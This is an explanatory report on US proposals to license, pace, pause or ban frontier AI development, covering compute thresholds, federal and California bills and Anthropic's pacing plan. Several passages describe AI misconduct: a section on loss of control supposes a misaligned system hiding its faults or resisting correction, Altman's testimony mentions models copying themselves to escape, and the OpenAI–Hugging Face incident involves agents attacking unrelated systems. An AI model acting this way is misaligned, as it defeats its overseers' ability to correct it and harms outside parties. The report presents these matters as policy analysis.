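# Licensing or Pausing Frontier AI: The Proposals and the Evidence for Them

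## What licenses, pauses and bans on AI would mean

Proposals to license, slow or halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would give governments a say in which systems companies may build, and how fast. They concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and the few companies that make them, called frontier developers. Under a license requirement, a company may not train, use or release a frontier model without government permission. A pause, or moratorium, halts the development of more capable models for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A ban has no planned end and usually targets superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

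Licensing is the older idea. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager (2023) summarized a white paper they had written with researchers from several institutions, including AI companies. They worried about models that could design chemical weapons, attack critical software or evade human control, and thought the right rules for such models "may even include licensing requirements". Proposals to slow development entered the mainstream later. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed two bills introduced in California that December and endorsed one that would limit the speed of AI research, adding that it would have seemed too risky to support a year earlier.

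### How a frontier model is made

A developer first needs many thousands of specialized AI chips in large data centers, which it either owns or rents from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. It then trains the model, which starts as an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with random values and no abilities. The developer runs vast amounts of data through the model and keeps adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Developers don't program the resulting skills by hand, and they often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training.

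*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) treated deployment as the third and last stage. It now makes more sense to split deployment into internal use and release to customers, because a company can use a finished model itself before any customer has access to it. Inside the company, the model can write code, run experiments and help build its successor. If each model helps build the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. According to *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (Focal News, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said this cycle speeds up both the technology and its dangers.

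Release to the public comes last and takes two forms. Most companies let customers use a model through a website or programming interface, and can later withdraw it. Makers of open-weight models instead publish the parameters, which anyone can download and modify. An order to withdraw such a model would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

A government can attach a rule to any of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second license to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. A rule that starts at release doesn't address theft of the weights during training, which was Smith's concern. It also doesn't cover recursive self-improvement, which a company could carry on for months without releasing anything.

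### Training compute and compute thresholds

Lawmakers have to say which models a rule covers before anyone knows what those models can do. They usually go by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The amount above which a rule applies is called a compute threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which is already law, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

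Some arithmetic gives a sense of the size. Take a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. In a large cluster, chips stand idle part of the time while data moves between them, so assume that each one averages 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Then

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

A week has 604,800 seconds, so the run takes about 413,000 chip-weeks. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish in a little over four weeks, and a cluster of 25,000 in about sixteen and a half. One chip would need almost 8,000 years. Faster chips would reduce these figures proportionally. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth as many chip-weeks, which is 10,000 of these chips for about four weeks.

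Such a threshold is attractive because a developer can work out in advance whether a training run will cross it, and few organizations can afford to cross it. Anderljung and colleagues expected the compute for a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so they expected the rules to affect almost no developers except those building such models.

But compute is only a proxy for capability, and a worse one each year, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. One of the new California bills, AB 1, would lower the state's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which may still be too high. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the other bill, SB 27, which uses the same figure. But in *Analyzing SB 27*, they say they think a newly trained model below that threshold can probably already outperform larger models that are several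 months old. If they are right, a company could do its most sensitive research with small, new models and stay outside the main limits.

### The measures, from mild to severe

The table ranks the measures by how much each takes out of a company's hands.

| Measure | What a company may no longer do |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Keep its safety plans and serious incidents to itself |
| Mandatory testing | Release a model, or in some versions use it internally, without the required tests |
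| Power to block | Release or go on running a model after a regulator has forbidden it |
| License | Train, use or release a covered model before a regulator has said yes |
| Limits on speed (pacing) | Increase capabilities, or the resources behind them, faster than the rules allow |
| Pause | Develop more capable models until a set date or until stated conditions hold |
| Ban | Build the prohibited kind of system at all |

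The details can upset this order. A license that every applicant gets is a lighter burden than a tight limit on speed.

Disclosure and testing leave the final decision with the company, though a bad test result may be hard to ignore if the public can read it. A power to block lets the government overrule the company, but the company may go ahead until a regulator objects, so the regulator has to find the danger in time. Under a license, the company must wait for approval and can't go ahead if the regulator does nothing. A license can also carry conditions. Smith's examples were secure facilities, repeated evaluations during training and monitoring after release. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before the US Congress would create a power to block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an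 advanced model.

Pacing addresses how fast new models are developed, whereas a regulator deciding on a license judges whether one model is safe enough. Someone who favors pacing may accept that each new model is tolerable and still object that they arrive faster than anyone can study them. SB 27, the California bill that Lifland and colleagues analyzed, has two main provisions. It would cap the share of a large developer's computing power that may go to frontier research and development, and it would impose a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. The company could still sell the model to customers during the wait. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait, and its severity depends almost entirely on those two numbers.

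Pauses differ in what they stop and what would end them. A halt to the development of more capable models can leave existing ones on the market. A pause may also cover only one kind of work. For example, KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that a second California proposal would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Representative Ro Khanna's planned federal bill would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). That bill is a pause in the sense used here because it has a condition for ending, although headlines call it a ban. A pause has the same effect as a ban if nobody can meet the conditions for ending it.

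A ban lasts longer than a pause but may be narrower. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep improving their models up to whatever threshold the law set. This may be why Sanders also wants a pause on advanced AI.

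### The worry behind the severe measures

People who favor the severe measures mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI. They argue, roughly, that developers cannot specify exactly what they want a model to do and can train it only indirectly, so a system may come to pursue aims that no one intended, a failure known as misalignment. As long as the system is less capable than the people in charge of it, they can notice the fault and retrain it or switch it off. A system more capable than people might foresee that correction would keep it from reaching its aim, almost whatever the aim was, so it might hide the fault or resist correction, and it might succeed. Recursive self-improvement would leave people less time to notice the fault. In the worst case, the result would be human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which writers on the subject call existential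 risk. The premise that developers cannot reliably control AI models has support well beyond those who want a ban. Anderljung and colleagues, who argued only for regulation, called reliable control "a largely unsolved technical problem". The later steps in the argument are much more controversial.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

As of December 9, 2026, no US federal or state law in force requires a license for frontier models, limits how fast they are developed, or pauses or bans their development. Existing laws are among the milder measures in the table. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

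Federal arrangements are voluntary. Executive Order 14409 set up a review of new models before release, which companies may decline. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). In practice, though, companies may already be waiting for approval that no statute requires. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the administration already does. In August five Democratic senators complained that federal oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, in Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And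 Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

The severe measures exist only as proposals. Congress has not passed Sanders's ban or any of the three main frontier AI bills, and unpassed bills will lapse when a new Congress convenes in January. One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would let a federal body require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

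California may move sooner. *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that legislators introduced AB 1, SB 27 and the proposed moratorium on December 7, and that the session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. AB 1 would let the state's emergency services office suspend a model's training, use or release, and the limits in SB 27 would start on April 1. Congress could still stop these measures by passing another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

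### What divides the positions

Some people want licenses, some want slower development, and some want a pause or a ban. Others reject all of these and think society should adapt to AI as it did to earlier technologies. Much of the disagreement is over how much the evidence can justify. No one has observed a superintelligence, so the case for severe measures has to rely on thought experiments, forecasts and the behavior of current models. Mowshowitz accepts the risk that California will implement SB 27 badly because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. A reader who expects it in thirty years, or never, has little reason to accept that risk.

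Even supporters of SB 27 doubt that parts of it would work. Lifland and colleagues point out that independent checks on companies' compute reports would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. No state legislature can solve the harder problem of developers in other countries.

Any of these measures would also shift power. Smith warned that overbroad restrictions could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies, and Anderljung and colleagues left open how to keep the industry from capturing its regulator. Mowshowitz answers that the California bills put real burdens only on the leading developers. That answer addresses the power of companies, but not the power of the officials who would decide which models may exist.

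Finally, people disagree about what a delay is worth. Lifland and colleagues hope that SB 27 could provide a year or so, "quite optimistically", for safety research and for federal and international agreements. But the benefits of AI would also come a year later, and a country that slowed down might lose ground to rivals that did not.

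## The case for licensing the companies that build the most powerful AI

Most companies may sell a product as soon as they believe it is safe, and courts deal with any damage afterwards. Supporters of licensing want developers of frontier models to show that a model is safe enough before they release it. If the evidence were inconclusive, the developer would have to wait.

### Why proof of safety should come first

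Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model on average, but not which skills the model will gain. Anderljung and colleagues called this the problem of unexpected capabilities. Tests after training miss some of these skills, and users discover them months after release, when they write new kinds of prompts, connect the model to other software or train it further. A law against specific dangerous uses would not cover a danger nobody has thought of, but an examiner with access to the finished model might notice it.

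If a model's dangers are discovered only after release, it may be too late to prevent harm. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but this won't take back a weapon design the model has already given someone, and nobody can switch off every copy of a model once its weights have been stolen or published.

Most of the people harmed by an AI disaster would be outside the company that caused it, so the company has too little reason to be careful. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it for another year, and that the early release has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to the public. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the gain. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion and it can expect to profit from the early release. These figures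 are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, and after an extinction no one would be alive to sue it.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that safety rules have an advantage over lawsuits when the party that causes the harm can't pay for it or is likely to escape a suit. Both conditions could hold for frontier AI. For example, investigators may never learn which model helped an attacker. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies know much more about their risks than officials do, which is also true of frontier AI. Supporters of licensing can reply that a company that needs permission has a reason to collect evidence about its risks and give it to officials. Licensing would also protect a careful developer from losing customers to less careful rivals, at least within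 one country.

The argument still depends on some estimate of the risk. If the chance of the same disaster were 0.01%, the expected damage would be $500 million, and the extra year of testing would cost more than it saved. The company's profit also understates the public's gain from a new model, because it leaves out benefits to outsiders, such as a patient who gets a better drug a year earlier.

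### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to industries that already require licenses. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues mentioned air travel, power generation and drug manufacturing, among others.

US drug law shows how a licensing system can develop. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed about 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit safety evidence before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration could object, but if it did nothing for 60 days, the drug could generally go on sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States, Congress turned this power to block drugs into a licensing system. Manufacturers now had to wait for the agency's approval and show that a drug was effective as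 well as safe.

Nuclear power requires approval at more than one stage, as does Smith's scheme for AI. Under the traditional US procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and then a license to run it. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and separately certify the airline that will fly it. An AI regulator could likewise approve each model, the company that makes it, or both.

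These examples show that democracies accept prior approval for products that can kill strangers. They are weaker evidence that a regulator could license AI effectively. An aircraft maker must show that any failure that would destroy the plane is "extremely improbable", which regulators have taken to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this rate from the failure rates of parts and decades of accident reports. No one has comparable data on how often a frontier model would do something catastrophic. Even with good data, approval can go wrong. US regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before governments grounded it.

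The drug laws also followed disasters, whereas advocates of AI licensing want to act before one. They can answer that a society survives a bad drug and learns from it, but the worst AI accident might kill everyone.

### The proposals of 2023 and what became of them

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the license away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He suggested testing, among other things, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

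Two months later Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, which experts and governments would first have to write. They suggested a license to deploy a frontier model widely and, more tentatively, another to develop one. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law that would reach beyond frontier models. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep its license, a company would need programs to manage risk, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents.

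The idea then lost ground in Washington. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a federal government that came to worry more about overregulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Individual senators kept trying. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill that would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, 2024). Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill for mandatory testing by the Energy Department before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

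OpenAI moved away from Altman's position. Its June 2026 blueprint for regulation would require a federal evaluation of every frontier model before release, but the evaluators could not block the release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical commentary on the blueprint, notes that a developer could also go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on whether the agency had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. From 1938 to 1962, drug companies could similarly sell a new drug if the regulator missed its deadline, but that regulator had the power to block the drug.

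Anthropic has also preferred something milder than licensing. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized a leaked draft bill the company had circulated to lawmakers. He thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was.

### How a licensing regime would work

A licensing regime first has to define which developers need a license. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act covered any developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the count included the original training run and any substantial modification afterwards. If modifications didn't count, a developer could stop just below the threshold and finish the model in a separate run.

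The next choice is when the company must apply. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote one of the most thorough proposals, a 2024 model bill reviewed by Mowshowitz. It combined permits with monitoring of AI hardware under a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. A regulator can use hardware monitoring to see who could train a large model. A training permit comes before the model exists, so the regulator can't test the model and has to judge from smaller models, the company's security and its plans for stopping if something goes wrong. No one can examine the model itself until the last stage, before internal use or release.

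Regulators could differ widely in what they then require the company to show. A lenient regulator might ask only for proof that the company had run certain tests. A stricter one would set limits on the results, for example that a model must not give useful help with a biological weapon even when skilled testers try to make it do so. The strictest would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) described several forms such an argument could take. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. As models improve, this stops being true, and the developer must argue instead that its safeguards would contain a dangerous model or that the model can be trusted, both of which are much harder to prove.

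A licensing requirement can turn into a pause. If the law required strong proof that a highly capable model was safe, and no one knew how to provide it, every application would fail until researchers learned how. Some supporters of licensing would welcome that, but a regulator under pressure to approve something might lower the standard instead.

Someone also has to test the models. The developer knows its model best but wants a favorable result. Outside firms may be more independent, unless they depend on developers for income. Government testers avoid that conflict of interest, but they need rare skills, a lot of computing power and access to valuable secrets.

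The regulator can then approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as release to a small group of customers first. To be fair, the regulator would have to give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. It also needs the power to suspend or revoke a license when new evidence appears. A company that hosts its model can comply within hours. An open-weight model can't be retrieved after release, so the regulator would have to be surer that it's safe before approving it.

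### Three bills before Congress

The three main federal bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but with different duties. The table is based on descriptions of the bills by Hashim and colleagues.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
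| Condition for release | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards, and no blocking order | No blocking order; no binding federal safety standards |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |

**MONITOR** is the closest of the three to what Altman proposed in 2023. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff (2026) had explained his reasons three months earlier in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that he had heard about an existential threat from AI for years and that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. His bill's approval requirement applies at release, so it would not by itself cover a company's internal use of a model.

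**SAFE** covers that gap by having evaluators test a model before the company deploys it internally as well as before release. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already evaluates AI models, limit the growth of capabilities, limit what goes into developing frontier models, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE the strongest of the three bills, although a developer that meets its standards can apparently proceed unless the Commerce Secretary objects.

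Under another clause in SAFE, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, but not for damage that exceeds what they can pay. The sponsors would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, argued that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

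The draft bill's main weakness is that most of its requirements would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The emergency power would start almost immediately, so for well over a year the Secretary could halt a model but would lack the mandatory tests that might show when a halt is needed.

**FRONTIER** relies more on outside scrutiny than on permission. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "a visibility bill at heart" but one with "a big stick attached". According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the July version set duties by developer size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need an outside party to certify that they followed their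 chosen safety framework. For very large developers, a verification organization would judge whether their safety practices were good enough. The government would license these organizations but not the developers themselves. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The July version would also have overridden some state laws. The revised one leaves stronger state laws in force, as do MONITOR and SAFE, but it no longer has the formal support of Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original. State law was also a bargaining point in the Senate, where a September draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, place a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

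### Approval without a licensing law

The Trump administration already controls some releases, but Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review in June 2026, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, which the order does not invoke.

Officials soon restricted models in other ways. That same month the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described as the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The order also took Fable away from the general public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent trigger was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government did not use a formal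 test or an agreed threshold for danger.

It relied on export control law, which fits badly. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a foreigner who can use a model has only potential access to outputs that do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release of technology. The bureau could in principle have added the model to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the category that would have covered model weights.

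On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of users vetted by the government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By mid-July officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases by private companies. Both statements can be true in a narrow sense, since the government can choose who may use a model without approving its release.

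The administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who may see it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were just as unsure about the "trusted partner" program, which gives its members early access to new models.

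The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call this a licensing system in all but name. The description fits the effect on companies, but the arrangement has no published standard for developers to meet and no licensing statute that a court could use to judge a refusal.

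Both sides of the licensing debate can cite this history. Supporters can argue that the government will intervene anyway when a model looks dangerous, so Congress should write down the rules. Transformer took a similar position when it called the Fable decision the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Opponents can argue that this history shows how officials use the power to decide which models may exist. Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration, and outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety.

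### Reserving the most powerful systems for one builder

*Taking Control* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, went much further than that year's licensing proposals. It called on governments to found a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. MAGIC would be a highly secure, internationally controlled institution that studied advanced AI and tried to make it safe. It would also maintain the means to halt AI development or deployment everywhere in an emergency.

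Their plan sorts AI projects by risk and training compute. The great majority would use too little compute to be affected. Before critical experiments, companies building powerful systems below a global compute cap would have to present evidence that the risk of extinction was under an acceptable limit. No company could train a model above the cap. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), a companion proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis, would make MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else.

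The main attraction of having a single builder is that it would end the race. If several licensed companies compete, each has a reason to submit its model as early as the rules allow and to argue for easier rules. A single builder would have no rival to beat, and guards would have only one set of model weights to protect. But no competitor would be there to catch the builder's mistakes, and its member governments would have to agree on who controls what it builds. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether countries would accept a moratorium on everyone else's development.

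MAGIC differs from even a strict license because the law would name in advance who may build above the cap. Any other company would have to stop there even if it met every safety standard, whereas under MONITOR a new company that satisfied the regulator could release its model, even if few managed to. US nuclear law has used both approaches. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the production of nuclear material a government monopoly, and in 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors with a license.

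As license conditions become more expensive to meet, licensing differs less in practice from a law that names the permitted companies. If only three companies can afford the tests, the security and the lawyers, both may produce nearly the same list of builders. Under licensing, though, a fourth company could still raise the money and apply, and if the regulator refused, the company could ask a court to compare the decision with the published standard.

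## The case for slowing AI development without stopping it

A license can hold back a model that fails its tests, but it doesn't limit how fast a company may build models that pass them. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the term "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), asking for limits on his own company as well as its rivals.

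### Why Amodei came to favor a slowdown

Amodei thinks proposals to pause or slow AI made little sense in 2023, because developers had no good use for the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, so safety researchers had little to study. He compares doing safety research on them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do both, and researchers can examine how they go wrong. He thinks a slowdown that gave developers even one or two more years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, if they used the time to work on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend).

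Two developments in 2026 convinced him that safety work could not keep up unless capabilities grew more slowly. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its training methods as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and it has since begun working with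 embedded evaluators.

Amodei still rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

The worry about authoritarian states also counts against a slowdown, though less strongly than against a pause. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) answers that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research. Amodei also wants the US to keep its export controls. He differs more clearly from people who want a pause in believing that safe development is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but for now the company makes that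 judgment about itself.

### Five principles for a law

The November essay outlines a federal law with five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test every frontier model.
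3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a new model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The growth of capabilities would have to stay in step with safety.

The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use through a defined administrative process. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports that power but expects constant disputes over its use because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland disagrees and would rather cap the computing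 power that companies spend on research. Officials can enforce a cap or a waiting period by counting chips or days, without having to decide whether a model is safe.

### How a waiting period works

Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and Amodei doesn't object to this. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, which would happen without human intervention or understanding. A waiting period would slow this process without requiring regulators to decide which research tasks are dangerous.

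A company that finishes training a model significantly more capable than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. During the wait, its researchers could keep working with help from older models, and the company could test or sell the new one. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

A rule would have to specify exactly when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a detailed version in which it starts when the company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the model in use is the one that went through the waiting period. This rule is broader than Amodei's because it forbids all internal use except safety testing. The waiting period would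 be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, since some faults, such as those of agents working in swarms, take longer to find. An auditor could allow early use of a named model in an emergency, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

The company could continue training during the wait. If it had to stop, annawang argues, it would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. It could also save up better training methods and apply them all at once afterwards.

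*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that a model be publicly available for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor. Developers could then learn from its behavior in ordinary use. A model too dangerous to release could therefore never help build the next one.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay in training. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

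### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would impose a waiting period and a cap on research compute from April 1, 2027. Both would apply to any developer that had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations and had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months.

Under the bill, the waiting period begins when the developer last changes a model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve how the developer designs and trains frontier models. Further training restarts the wait, so a developer that wanted to use a model for either purpose would have to leave one version unchanged for the whole period.

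A law could slow AI development without stopping it by capping the share of compute that a company uses to make its models more capable. Training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research would all count toward the cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a similar measure and gives the example of a company that devotes 64% of its compute to this work. If a law capped that share at 15%, the company could use the rest to serve customers or study safety.

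A formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves the company with 23% of its former research compute. If labor stays the same, progress continues at 0.23^0.45, or about 52%, of its former speed. The slowdown would be greater under SB 27, because the cap also limits how many AI agents can work as researchers.

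But the cap limits research to a share of total compute, and the total is growing. If a company's compute grew by 180% a year, 15% of it would, after about 17 months, be as much compute as the original 64%. Research would still be slower than without a cap, but a legislature would have to keep tightening the cap to hold it at the lower speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities, by about a year.

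A cap on R&D compute reduces research immediately, while a waiting period before deployment matters more as progress accelerates. When models improve slowly, a 60-day-old model is nearly as useful as the latest one, but if AI comes to do most of the research, a model that old may be far behind. For this reason, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining the two measures, as SB 27 does, if politically feasible.

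From July 2027, the bill would also let California's emergency services office limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. The attorney general could seek a court order and, for each violation, daily fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill does not yet specify that percentage.

Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, found several ways around it. A startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the developer might then get the results. Each developer could also choose how to measure its compute, and would presumably choose the method that made its research share look smallest.

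### How much time a wait would buy

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's proposal using the AI Futures Project's most recent computer model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly automates its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about 126 days and a 14-day wait by about 37. They concluded that Amodei's current proposals would not delay superintelligence by the year or two he hopes for.

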